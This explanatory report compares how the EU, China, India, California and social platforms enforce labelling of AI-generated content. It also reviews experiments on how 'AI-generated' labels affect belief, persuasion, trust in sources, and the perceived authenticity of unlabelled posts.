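When a deepfake reaches viewers without a label, the AI company may have failed to mark it, the uploader may have failed to declare it, or the platform may have ignored a mark. To punish any of them, an authority has to find the responsible party, prove the breach and have some power over the offender. Some duties make this much easier than others:

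| Duty | Who enforces it | What they must prove | Whom they must watch | Most severe penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: providers mark | AI Office and national authorities | The tool's output has no adequate mark | Perhaps a few thousand companies | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU: professionals label deepfakes | Mostly national authorities | This party used AI professionally to make this deepfake | Every business and professional creator | The same |
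| China: providers, users and platforms | Internet regulator, with telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities | A label or metadata is missing | AI services, platforms and hundreds of millions of users | Loss of business permits, or criminal liability in severe cases |
| India: large platforms verify declarations | Mainly courts, in cases about users' posts | The platform failed to verify or label | Platforms with over five million users | Loss of legal protection for users' content |
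| California: providers mark, platforms disclose | Attorney General and local government lawyers | A mark is missing, or a platform doesn't show it | Providers and large platforms | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| Platforms' own rules: uploaders declare | The platform | Whatever the platform accepts as evidence | Every uploader | Loss of the account |

The Californian amount is the one in the Act's original 2024 text.

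### Why a missing mark is easier to prove than a false declaration

An inspector who suspects that an AI tool doesn't mark its videos can generate a hundred of them and run the provider's detector on each. If the detector finds nothing, the inspector has evidence that anyone can reproduce, and doesn't have to identify any users. Inspectors can test platforms in much the same way. Cases will be harder when the marks exist but don't survive cropping, because providers only have to do what is technically feasible.

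The authority has to investigate each false declaration separately. If the uploader answered "No" and the video still has Content Credentials from an AI tool, they plainly contradict the answer. Otherwise the authority needs the original file, the AI company's records or a confession, since a classifier gives only a probability. Even proof that AI made the video doesn't show that the uploader knew, because the clip may have come from a friend.

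There are also far too many videos to investigate. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports 602 million generative AI users in China and more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, or about 5.5 million a day.

Platforms can act on weaker evidence because they write the rules and control the accounts. YouTube can add a label and Instagram can stop recommending a post without proving anything in court, even if the uploader is anonymous and lives abroad. But the most a platform can take away is the account, which matters a great deal to a creator with a million followers and hardly at all to someone who opened one yesterday to spread a single fake.

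### Fines in the EU

The maximum fine for breaking the EU's marking and labelling rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The 3% figure is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €100 billion risks a fine of up to €3 billion.

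Fines for small and medium-sized businesses are capped at the lower of the two figures. Jarovsky notes that slightly larger companies, known as small mid-caps, have the same cap for breaches of the marking rule. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000. An influencer who earns €50,000 a year and counts as a small business would pay at most €1,500 for an unlabelled deepfake, which might be less than they earned from the post.

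The European Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems, such as Google's Gemini, that run on a model from the same provider. National market surveillance authorities supervise most of the rest, including apps built on other companies' models, which were among the least likely to mark their output in 2025. They also supervise nearly all professional users.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities, so a researcher who finds that a tool leaves its files unmarked can give them much of the evidence they need. Companies that haven't signed the Code of Practice can expect more requests for information and for access to test their marks. The authorities may reduce a signatory's fine because of its commitments under the Code.

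No EU authority appears to have announced a fine under these rules by early December 2026, when the duty to mark the output of older systems had applied for only a few days. No penalties seem to have been announced under California's Act, whose platform duties begin in January, or under India's amendments. India's rules have applied since February, but the loss of legal protection affects a platform only when someone takes it to court over a user's post.

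### Chinese campaigns since September 2025

China is the only one of the four with a substantial public record of enforcement. Its labelling Measures leave penalties to other laws. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists fines, suspension of business and loss of permits among the possible consequences.

Penalties in published cases against AI services have been milder. In April 2026, the regulator took action against three services for failing to label their output. *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (GMT8 Press, 2026) names them as the video editor CapCut, known in China as Jianying, the Cat Box app and the Instant Dream AI website. Xinhua reports that the services received warnings and orders to correct the problem, and the authorities also penalised the individuals responsible.

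A September case shows how simple it can be to prove a labelling violation. A company in Sichuan offered a chatbot and an image generator inside the messaging app WeChat. The Cyberspace Administration of China found no visible labels on the output, no metadata in the files and no labels on exported content, and the company had also skipped a required security assessment. The authorities ordered the service offline. The notice describing the case also lists fines for several companies over hacked websites and leaked data, but no fine in this case.

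Action against uploaders has been on a much larger scale. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) describes a campaign announced in February as the first major enforcement action the regulator had disclosed under the labelling rules. According to TechNode (2026), the violations included invented stories, false incidents and impersonation of public figures.

A broader campaign against AI misuse began in April. The targets of its first phase included poor labelling, unregistered models and poisoned training data, according to the financial newspaper 证券时报's *清朗AI专项行动首阶段成果公布 2.6万余个账号被处置*. The second phase targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). 中国网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) lists seven groups of example cases from this phase, including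 fake disaster footage, but does not mention a missing label as the offence in any of them.

A separate campaign on labels for short videos began in May. It covered staged scenes as well as AI content, and the example cases that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in July all involved invented or acted stories.

| Announced in 2026 | Target | Content | Accounts | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
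| February | Unlabelled AI content | Over 543,000 items removed | 13,421 penalised | None reported |
| April | AI services that failed to label | None reported | None reported | 3 |
| July | AI misuse, first phase | Over 6 million items removed | Over 26,000 | Over 14,000 AI products |
| July | Short videos without proper labels | Over 241,000 removed; about 1.275 million labels corrected or added | Over 21,000 | Some smaller platforms, number not given |
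| September | AI misuse, second phase | Over 5.61 million items removed | Over 49,000 | Over 2,400 websites and apps |
| September | Single case | None reported | None reported | 1 |

Adding these figures together would be misleading, because the campaigns overlap in time and most of the removed items were in campaigns that also targeted other offences. Even the February figure covers both missing labels and deception. It amounts to one penalised account for every 45,000 users of generative AI in China, so the regulator is unlikely to directly penalise an ordinary user who forgets a label.

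People who use AI to spread rumours face more serious consequences. In March 2025, a user named Xu had an app's AI write a story claiming that a celebrity had gambled away a fortune. The police announced their findings four days after the story appeared, and Xu received eight days of administrative detention, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. The labelling rules took effect almost six months later, so the authorities did not need them to punish the rumour. 证券时报 reports that in 2026 police detained someone for using AI to spread a false story about the founder of a drinks company. Courts can also hold users liable, as China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* reported in July 2026.

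### Real photographs labelled "Made with AI"

Stricter enforcement gives platforms a reason to label more content, including content that shouldn't have a label. Meta had this problem in 2024, when Instagram began putting "Made with AI" on pictures whose metadata recorded the use of AI. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs they had edited in Adobe Photoshop. Several Photoshop tools triggered it even when AI had left at least 99% of the picture untouched, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024).

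The error was in the label's wording, because most people would take "Made with AI" to mean that AI had made the whole picture. The metadata correctly recorded that someone had used an AI tool, and Instagram had read it correctly. TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'* quotes an explanation that the platform was "just respecting the file's mark".

Meta renamed the label "AI info" in July 2024 but didn't change which pictures received it. A photo with a speck of dust removed still got the same label as an image generated from a prompt, as PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) points out. In September, Meta moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited, but kept it on the post for content that AI had generated. This made the label less unfair to photographers but made deceptive edits to real pictures harder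 to notice.

If a mark records only that AI was involved, a platform can't tell whether the edit changed a speck or a protester. Instagram's December 2026 rule exempts minor edits, so its systems need either more detailed marks or some way to judge the edit from the picture.

### What a 1% error rate does

Classifiers can make a different mistake and flag a picture that no AI tool has touched. There is little public evidence on how often this happens on social media. Rijsbosch and colleagues saw no clear signs of AI in five labelled posts. These were about 1.5% of all the posts without such signs, and some of the labels may have been right. OCPL cites figures that commercial detectors catch 91% of fully generated images and 55% of partly edited ones, but these rates don't measure how often the detectors flag genuine pictures.

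Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, 10% of them AI-generated, and runs a classifier that catches 91% of the AI content and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | AI-generated | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 91,000 | 9,000 | 100,000 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 891,000 | 900,000 |

The platform would mislabel 9,000 genuine posts and correctly label 91,000 synthetic ones, so about one label in eleven would be wrong. If it caught only 55% of the AI content, about one label in seven would be wrong. An accuracy of "99% on genuine content" therefore sounds better than it is, because there is so much genuine content that even a 1% error rate produces many wrong labels.

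For an individual creator, the errors accumulate. Someone who posts 200 genuine videos a year can expect two wrong flags, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a classifier that mistakes an artist's style for AI once is likely to do so again. Other creators will then have fewer wrong flags, while the artist may have dozens. This is particularly serious on a platform that restricts the accounts of repeat offenders, as Instagram now does.

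### Appeals on YouTube and Instagram

YouTube lets creators overrule its detection system, so a creator can remove a label in seconds, whether it was a mistake or correct. Creators can't overrule a label based on Content Credentials, so a system that relies on them might cause more trouble for a photographer whose real picture was marked after a trivial AI edit than for someone whose fake has no mark.

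Instagram reviews appeals instead of accepting the creator's answer. Creators can appeal decisions about individual posts and, according to Engadget's *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*, about profiles that Instagram suspects of featuring an AI-generated person. Hutchinson expects the December rules to produce more false positives. A topical video can lose most of its audience if it goes even a few days without recommendations while the creator waits for a review.

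Sunnetci reports that Instagram says an AI label doesn't itself reduce a post's visibility. A photographer whose picture is wrongly flagged can therefore wait for a reviewer, who may disagree, or regain reach immediately by falsely declaring the picture AI-generated. Some photographers will choose the false label because it restores their reach sooner.

Reviewers also have difficulty telling honest appeals from dishonest ones. In the example above, if half of the 9,000 people with wrongly flagged posts appeal, along with 10% of the 91,000 whose posts are AI-generated, the platform receives 4,500 honest appeals and 9,100 dishonest ones. Most of the files have no readable mark, which is why the platform needed the classifier. A photographer may be able to supply the camera's original file, but someone who received a genuine clip through a messaging app has no comparable evidence.

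Platforms could help outsiders judge these systems by publishing how many labels they remove on appeal. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* gives totals for posts with the "AI info" label that users saw or clicked on, but these totals don't show how many labels were wrong. Even a count of successful appeals would miss wrong labels that people never noticed or didn't bother to contest.

### Privacy and the search for the creator

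The European Commission rejects marks that identify the person who made a file, although they would make it easier to punish uploaders. It explains in its guidelines that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, so providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. They should also delete any other personal data once detection is complete. The Commission bases this on data protection law, which allows companies to process only the data they need, and a platform can label a video correctly without knowing who typed the prompt.

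The protection matters most to people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a satirist who mocks a powerful politician or an employee who uses an AI voice to describe misconduct at work. If every file could be traced to an account, they might not publish.

China's regulator, by contrast, wants labels to help establish who generated the content, and Xinhua describes the metadata as a means of "tracing responsibility". An authority that finds a fake can give the AI company the content number from the metadata, and the company may be able to find the customer in its records. The logs that companies must keep for six months can also help identify the customer when output was supplied without a visible label.

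The Chinese argument is that a label alone does little for the victims. Geopolitechs describes fake recordings of Lei Jun, chief executive of the electronics company Xiaomi, that received more than 120 million views in 2024. Lei complained the following year about abuse of face-swapping and voice imitation. A "suspected AI" notice might have warned some viewers, but it wouldn't have helped Lei find the people responsible. *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (中新网, 2026) reports that Chinese regulators were still taking action against AI impersonation of public figures in November 2026.

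The EU requires professionals to label deepfakes, but its marks don't help authorities find a professional who fails to do so. China can trace a file more easily, but mainly if the user hasn't changed or removed the metadata. A careful forger can strip the metadata or use a foreign tool, while the record remains on files from millions of people who had nothing to hide. The EU's choice fits its reliance on providers, because an inspector doesn't need any user's name to prove that a tool fails to mark its output.

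### When a labelling rule becomes a speech rule

Meta adopted labels in 2024 partly as an alternative to removing manipulated media, to avoid "unnecessarily restricting freedom of speech" (quoted in PetaPixel). A label leaves the post online and lets people decide what to think of it. This argument for labels is weaker if a missing label can get a post removed or an account closed. A government or platform that dislikes a post can then act against it for lacking a label, without having to show that it is false or harmful.

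The Chinese short-video campaign gives this objection some support. The regulator silenced or closed accounts that had posted unlabelled scenes of a single father delivering food with his child, or of quarrels between wives and their mothers-in-law. It accused the creators of deception, and also of exaggerating misery and family conflict and aggravating social anxiety. An authority that punishes unlabelled fiction for its mood could use the same power against a sketch about unemployment.

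But other accounts that the regulator closed had staged stories, such as an appeal for donations to a seriously ill child, and any viewers who gave money would have wanted to know that it was an act. The regulator also didn't treat every missing label as a reason for removal. Platforms corrected or added about five labels for every video they removed, which is closer to the original idea of labelling as a milder remedy than removal.

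## What labels do to belief and trust in the labelled content

A viewer who sees an "AI" label on the fake flood video may react in several ways, which researchers measure separately:

- *Recognition*: does the viewer think that AI made the video?
- *Belief*: does the viewer think that the high street flooded?
- *Persuasion*: does the post change the viewer's opinion, for instance on whether the town should pay for flood defences?
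- *Source trust*: does the viewer think less of the person or news site that posted it?

An AI label gives information only about the first of these. Its effect on the other three depends on what viewers infer from it, which may be too little or too much.

### Knowing that a video is fake and believing it anyway

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, using deepfakes made for the study so that no participant could have seen them before. The video showed a fictional local official, John Carter, apparently admitting on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. In the larger experiment, others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. A control group watched a version in which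 noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), where 0 meant "impossible to say".

The larger experiment had these results:

| Video and warning | Average guilt rating | Thought Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Confession inaudible | −0.29 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
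| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real video, general warning | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Real video, false deepfake warning | 1.29 | 65.8% |

The deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control group without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the effect. A false warning also made people doubt the real video, which would help an official who had been filmed taking a real bribe.

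Many people who recognised the deepfake still relied on it. In the smaller experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants said the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 cited its content as a reason to think Carter guilty. A third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Of the 30 warned participants who recognised it as fake, 15 believed the confession because of the video.

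Carter doesn't exist, so even the "real" video was fiction. Participants may have judged Carter guilty in the way film audiences judge a villain guilty, even though they know an actor plays the part. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. Some of their groups were also small, and only 34 people were in the group that saw the deepfake after a specific warning.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, resolves the concern about sample size but still uses a fictional case. It reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake video of a witness naming a local politician as the driver. Some were warned that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was probably false. They still rated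 the politician's guilt well above the level in a group that saw no video.

In one of these experiments, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. When the witness was introduced as a fraudster and viewers were also warned about the video, it still had about half the effect it had when he was introduced as a doctor and there was no warning.

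Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep using a discredited accusation because it fills a gap in their understanding of what happened. The written account didn't identify the driver, so participants who disregarded the deepfake had no culprit. A fake flood video that appears during a real storm, before any reporter reaches the town, could fill a similar gap.

Both teams showed their warnings before the video, and Spearing and colleagues kept theirs on screen for at least five seconds. A social media label is usually a few words next to a video that is already playing, so it probably has less effect.

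### How much an AI label reduces belief

Experiments with ordinary-looking posts find smaller effects. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) describes two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some posts had no label, and others had one of several labels in a small banner below the picture. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

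On average, the labels reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.25 takes someone from believing the claim more than 50% of the unlabelled group do to believing it more than about 40% do. The plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief by only 0.14 standard deviations in the experiment that compared it with existing platform labels.

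Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a larger effect among 877 German Instagram users. Participants saw twelve Instagram-style posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures, and rated whether the event in each picture had really happened. In the groups with labels, three of the six AI pictures had one. An "AI-generated" label lowered the rating by 0.27 standard deviations, or about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The country, the year and the mix of real and AI pictures all differed from the American study, so it's unclear why the effect was larger.

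Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the EU and the US to judge the claims in 24 posts each, answering yes or no. Some posts had AI-generated pictures and others had pictures made by people. When a false claim came with an AI picture, participants correctly rejected it 82.1% of the time without a label and 84.9% of the time with one. The label therefore prevented about three mistakes in every hundred of these judgements, or roughly one in six of the mistakes people made without it.

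These effects are worthwhile if a label costs almost nothing and millions of people see it, but they are far too small to make a convincing fake harmless.

### What happens to true claims

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether labels make people judge claims more carefully, which would reduce belief in false claims but not in true ones. They included true claims with AI-generated pictures, such as a post about Lady Gaga's role in a television series. Participants in the groups with labels were less likely to believe these true claims than participants who saw no labels. Those in the groups with labels seem to have treated "AI-generated" as a sign that the claim was false.

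To measure whether people could tell true claims from false ones, the researchers used a score called *sensitivity*:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here *H* is the share of true claims a person accepts, *F* is the share of false claims they accept, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A score of zero means the person accepts true and false claims equally often. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 in the groups with labels.

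At participants' average level of scepticism, a score of 0.47 corresponds to accepting about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, and a score of 0.41 to about 40% and 25%. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, and it partly reflects judgements of posts without a label. But it isn't the improvement that a safeguard against misinformation should produce.

The true claims were somewhat artificial because the researchers couldn't find enough accurate posts with realistic AI pictures. They instead took pictures from misleading posts and rewrote the captions. Participants may have distrusted some of these posts because news organisations rarely illustrate true stories with such pictures. If AI illustrations become common, people may stop finding them suspicious.

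Experiments with text give mixed results. Altay and Gilardi found that an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, even when they were true or written by a person. Wittenberg and colleagues explain that participants assumed AI had fabricated the whole story. A newspaper that used AI only to shorten an accurate headline could lose credibility because readers would assume no journalist was involved. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe the effect as small.

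By contrast, *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and Yang in which labels on health information had no significant overall effect.

In a study in the journal *JCOM*, AI labels made true posts less credible and false ones more credible, according to the press release *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026). ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports that Lin and Zhang showed 433 participants eight posts on food safety and disease, in the style of the Chinese social network Weibo. OpenAI's GPT-4 had written accurate and misleading versions of the posts from an official list of debunked rumours.

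The increase for false posts contradicts the experiments with pictures, possibly because pictures and text support a claim differently. A picture labelled as AI-generated loses its value as a photograph of an event. A paragraph about food poisoning doesn't depend on that kind of evidence, and some readers may think AI is knowledgeable or impartial. This explanation is speculative, and a single experiment with eight posts can't establish that labels generally have this effect on false text.

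### Arguments persuade with or without a label

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024, they asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes or allowing imports of medicines. Participants then read a GPT-4o-written argument for the policy and rated their support again. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same text, but some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and others were told nothing about its author.

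On average, support rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that AI was the author. But the increase in support among people who saw the label differed by only 0.11 points from the increase among those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the argument's effect. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was.

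Older participants were an exception. Their views shifted about three points less when the argument was attributed to AI than when it was attributed to a human expert.

The experiment presented AI favourably, as "an expert AI model". Platforms don't use that wording in their labels, and a plainer notice might make readers more sceptical. The policies were also not widely discussed, so participants' opinions on them were easier to change than their views on abortion or immigration would be. But these conditions should have made any difference between the labels easier to detect, and the researchers chose the policies partly for that reason. Clark and Lewandowsky cite similar findings for political messages tailored to the reader and for moral advice from a language model.

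This result doesn't necessarily count against labels. The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors in them. A reader can judge such an argument on its merits, so it would be odd to reject it just because a machine wrote it. A flood video, by contrast, supports its claim only if a camera recorded a real flood. Laws that require labels on AI-written political text can therefore let readers know who or what wrote it, but they probably can't protect readers from a persuasive campaign.

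### Trust in the person or outlet behind the content

An honest label can damage the reputation of whoever uses it. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found in experiments with more than 3,000 participants that disclosing AI use reduced trust because people saw the use of AI as less legitimate. Trust fell even among those who had already suspected AI.

Context affects the size of this penalty. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study by Jakesch and colleagues of human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles. Social media feeds are now such a mix, so creators who label their posts will probably lose some trust.

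LeeYouk cites research by Li and Lu in which readers responded better to AI-generated news pictures when the outlet said it wanted to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money. Even so, they trusted the outlet less than if it had used photographs. In another study that LeeYouk cites, detailed disclosures in news articles led more readers to check the sources but also reduced trust and subscriptions, even though participants had said they preferred the detail.

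A news site that labels an AI picture of a flood may therefore lose trust, while a rival that hides its use of AI keeps it. Viewers can still judge a creator separately from whether they believe a picture. LeeYouk tested a system in which creators explained how they had used AI in posts about the US-Iran conflict. Some of the 15 viewers approved of a creator's explanation but still didn't trust what the picture showed.

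### What wording and placement change

Researchers distinguish *process labels*, such as "AI-generated", which state how content was made, from *harm labels*, such as "False", which warn that it may mislead. Some words suggest both. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that when Epstein and colleagues tested possible terms, people correctly connected "AI Generated" with AI but thought that "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" implied an intention to mislead.

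Wittenberg and colleagues compared how much these wordings reduce belief:

| Experiment | Wording | Fall in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Generated using AI | 0.14 |
| October 2023 | Reviewed by fact-checkers ("False") | 0.23 |
| October 2023 | Altered, manipulated or fabricated | 0.27 |
| December 2023 | Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead | 0.28 |
| December 2023 | Generated using AI, and could mislead | 0.34 |

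In the October experiment, the "Manipulated" label reduced belief significantly more than the AI label did, but the "False" label did not. In December, labels that combined both kinds of information had the largest effects, though these were no larger than the sum of the two parts' separate effects.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found that a harm label reading "Misleading" reduced belief by 0.28 standard deviations, about as much as an "AI-generated" label (0.27). But the small print under "Misleading" also said that the post contained AI-generated media, so the result shows that an extra warning made little difference to people who could already read that AI was involved. They didn't test a harm label that doesn't mention AI.

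Viewers may also take a process label as a warning. "AI-generated" literally describes only how content was made, but participants in the American experiments said that all the labels, including that one, at least somewhat helped them judge whether the content was true.

Clark and Lewandowsky found that a general reminder that deepfakes exist didn't help people recognise the fake confession, but made them less likely to believe both the fake and the real one. They therefore advise against such reminders. A platform that displayed "Some videos may be AI-generated" above every feed would make people more doubtful without telling them which videos to doubt.

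A label's visual design mostly affects whether people notice it and take it seriously. Gamage and colleagues compared ten designs that differed in tone, colour and icons, position, and level of detail. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that all ten led people to think that AI had generated or edited the content, but people trusted some designs more than others.

The experiments probably overestimate the effect of labels that are easy to miss. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they had overlooked the banner at first, even though the survey showed a single post. If a label reduces belief by 0.27 standard deviations among people who notice it, and only one viewer in three does, the average reduction is 0.09. Moving a label from the description to the picture could therefore matter more than choosing between "AI-generated" and "Misleading". A warning that covers the picture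 until the viewer clicks would be harder to miss, but excessive for most harmless AI content.

### Labels about origin or labels about harm

People who think that origin labels have the wrong target can make their case with four posts during a storm:

| Post | Misleading? | Origin label | Harm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI video of a flood that never happened | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI picture with accurate flood-safety advice | No | Yes | No |
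| Real video of an old flood, presented as today's | Yes | No | Yes |
| Real video of today's flood | No | No | No |

An origin label separates the misleading posts from the others in only two of the four cases. It casts doubt on good advice and misses real pictures with false captions, a long-standing and simple deception on social media. Better watermarks or detectors would not fix this, because the old flood video contains no AI content to detect. Rijsbosch and colleagues also found AI content that could do harm without qualifying as a deepfake, such as clearly stylised depictions of politicians.

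The experiments strengthen this argument because viewers treat origin as evidence about truth, so labelling the safety advice can make them trust it less. Viewers might also pay less attention to labels if millions of harmless posts carry them. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that labels lose some of their effect when people see them repeatedly, so a viewer who has scrolled past fifty labelled pet videos may ignore the label on the fake flood.

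Supporters of a right to know reply that labels have purposes besides preventing false beliefs. People may want to know whether a singer, a landscape or a model's body is real even if nobody has made a false claim about it. Some participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups wanted labels to distinguish the work of human artists or to correct unrealistic expectations of reality. In the survey, 75.7% of participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5% did not. Gallegos and colleagues point out that disclosure may help people choose what to read, whether or not it changes their opinions.

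Origin labels also require less judgement than harm labels. Before putting a harm label on a flood video, somebody has to investigate whether it is misleading, which gives a platform, a fact-checker or a government the power to decide what is true. Half of the 18 people in the focus groups were worried about who would control labels. At first, some participants wanted labels only on contentious pictures, such as those of politicians, and not on pictures of dogs or pies. Most eventually preferred a label on every AI image because they couldn't agree on where to draw the line.

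The right-to-know argument is a convincing reason to have labels, but it depends on viewers understanding what they mean. Someone who concludes from an "AI-generated" label that accurate safety advice is false has learned how the advice was made but been misled about whether it's true. Support for labels among the survey's participants may rest on the same misunderstanding, since many seem to have valued them as a guide to truth. Höltervennhoff and colleagues want platforms to explain that an AI label doesn't indicate whether a claim is true, but they leave it to future research to test whether such explanations work.

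Labels could also give viewers evidence instead of a category. *Beyond "Made with AI"* compared a graded indicator of a text's provenance with a yes-or-no AI label and with no label. Participants were better at telling true statements from AI's errors with the graded indicator, which they treated as a sign of how much evidence supported the text. Such an indicator would be harder to build for a short video with no sources.

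The case against origin labels is strongest when governments or platforms offer them as a substitute for fact-checking. It is much weaker as a case for abolishing them, because a platform can use both. It can automatically put a neutral AI label on realistic AI content and reserve a clear warning for posts that someone has found misleading, including real footage with a false caption. Warnings that sound more certain need stronger evidence.

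### Whether it matters who applied the label

Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend that all platforms show who applied an AI label, as TikTok and Instagram do. But no published experiment seems to have compared people's reactions to the same post labelled "the creator says this is AI" and "the platform detected AI". Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that future studies compare warnings from creators, platforms, fact-checkers, the police and governments.

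Experiments with a deepfake video suggest that a platform's warning has limited influence on viewers. The warning appeared to come from the social media platform. In the first experiment, 52 people saw the warning and recognised the deepfake. Only 22 of them mentioned the warning as a reason, while 32 mentioned something in the video itself, such as a visual flaw.

LeeYouk's study comes closest to comparing creators' disclosures with automatic detection. It showed 15 viewers a creator's disclosures, a history of the creator's earlier disclosures, and an automatic detection result. Viewers used the disclosures and the history to judge whether a creator was trustworthy, but they questioned the detector's reliability. Because the sample was small and viewers saw both kinds of information together, the study can't show which would have had more effect alone.

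The focus groups seem to suggest the opposite. Participants considered self-declaration the least reliable way to find AI content, and many preferred metadata. However, their main worry was that dishonest people wouldn't declare, which is a reason to distrust the absence of a label rather than a label that a creator has added. Opinions on automatic detection also vary. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study by Shusas and Forte in which young adults largely trusted it.

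The effect of who applies the label could differ between the four outcomes. A creator's admission may be the most convincing evidence that a video is AI-generated, while a platform's notice may damage the creator's reputation more because it suggests that the creator hid something. In Wu and colleagues' model, this damage is part of the creator's incentive to declare AI use. If viewers don't notice or care who applied the label, the platform has to rely on its own penalties to encourage creators to declare.

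## What partial labelling does to unlabelled content

A viewer who has scrolled past several videos labelled "AI" may assume that the next unlabelled one is real. Researchers call this the *implied authenticity effect*. If the effect is strong, a platform that labels a third of its deepfakes could make the rest more convincing, even if every label is correct.

Rijsbosch and colleagues warn that AI labels can make unlabelled AI content seem more truthful. The studies they cite include two experiments published in 2026, one by Pawelczyk and colleagues and one by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. In both, labels made people trust some unlabelled posts more, but the effects were clearest for real photographs rather than unlabelled AI pictures.

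### What the experiments found

In the experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, people who saw labels on some of the AI-made pictures believed the unlabelled pictures, both real and AI-made, slightly more than people who saw no labels. The difference was about 2 points on a 100-point scale (0.057 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100). A label lowered belief in the picture it was attached to by 9 points, about five times as much.

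The increase was 2.4 points for the real photographs and 1.1 points for the unlabelled AI pictures, though the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The sample was too small to establish that the two increases differ. If they do, this side effect is mostly welcome, because it mainly made people more willing to believe real news photographs.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a more harmful effect. Participants who saw labels on AI pictures were worse at rejecting false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. Their model's coefficients imply that correct rejections of a typical claim of this kind fell from about 72% to 68%. This harm was roughly as large as the labels' benefit for false claims with AI pictures. The labels had no significant effect on belief in true claims with human-made pictures.

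AI labels on some posts may make misleading posts without labels more believable, such as an old but real flood video presented as today's. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that viewers may expect the platform to label everything false, or may watch so closely for AI that they pay less attention to older tricks.

The participants didn't trust the labels much. In one group, every AI picture had a label, yet 67.3% of the participants said they had noticed some without one. The question may have prompted that answer. In another group, a third of the posts were mislabelled, and people still used the labels to judge claims. So users who say they distrust a labelling system may rely on it anyway.

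Other experiments have found different effects on unlabelled content. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two survey experiments with 11,044 people, in which partial labelling made unlabelled content in political news posts seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines, perhaps because people judge text and pictures differently.

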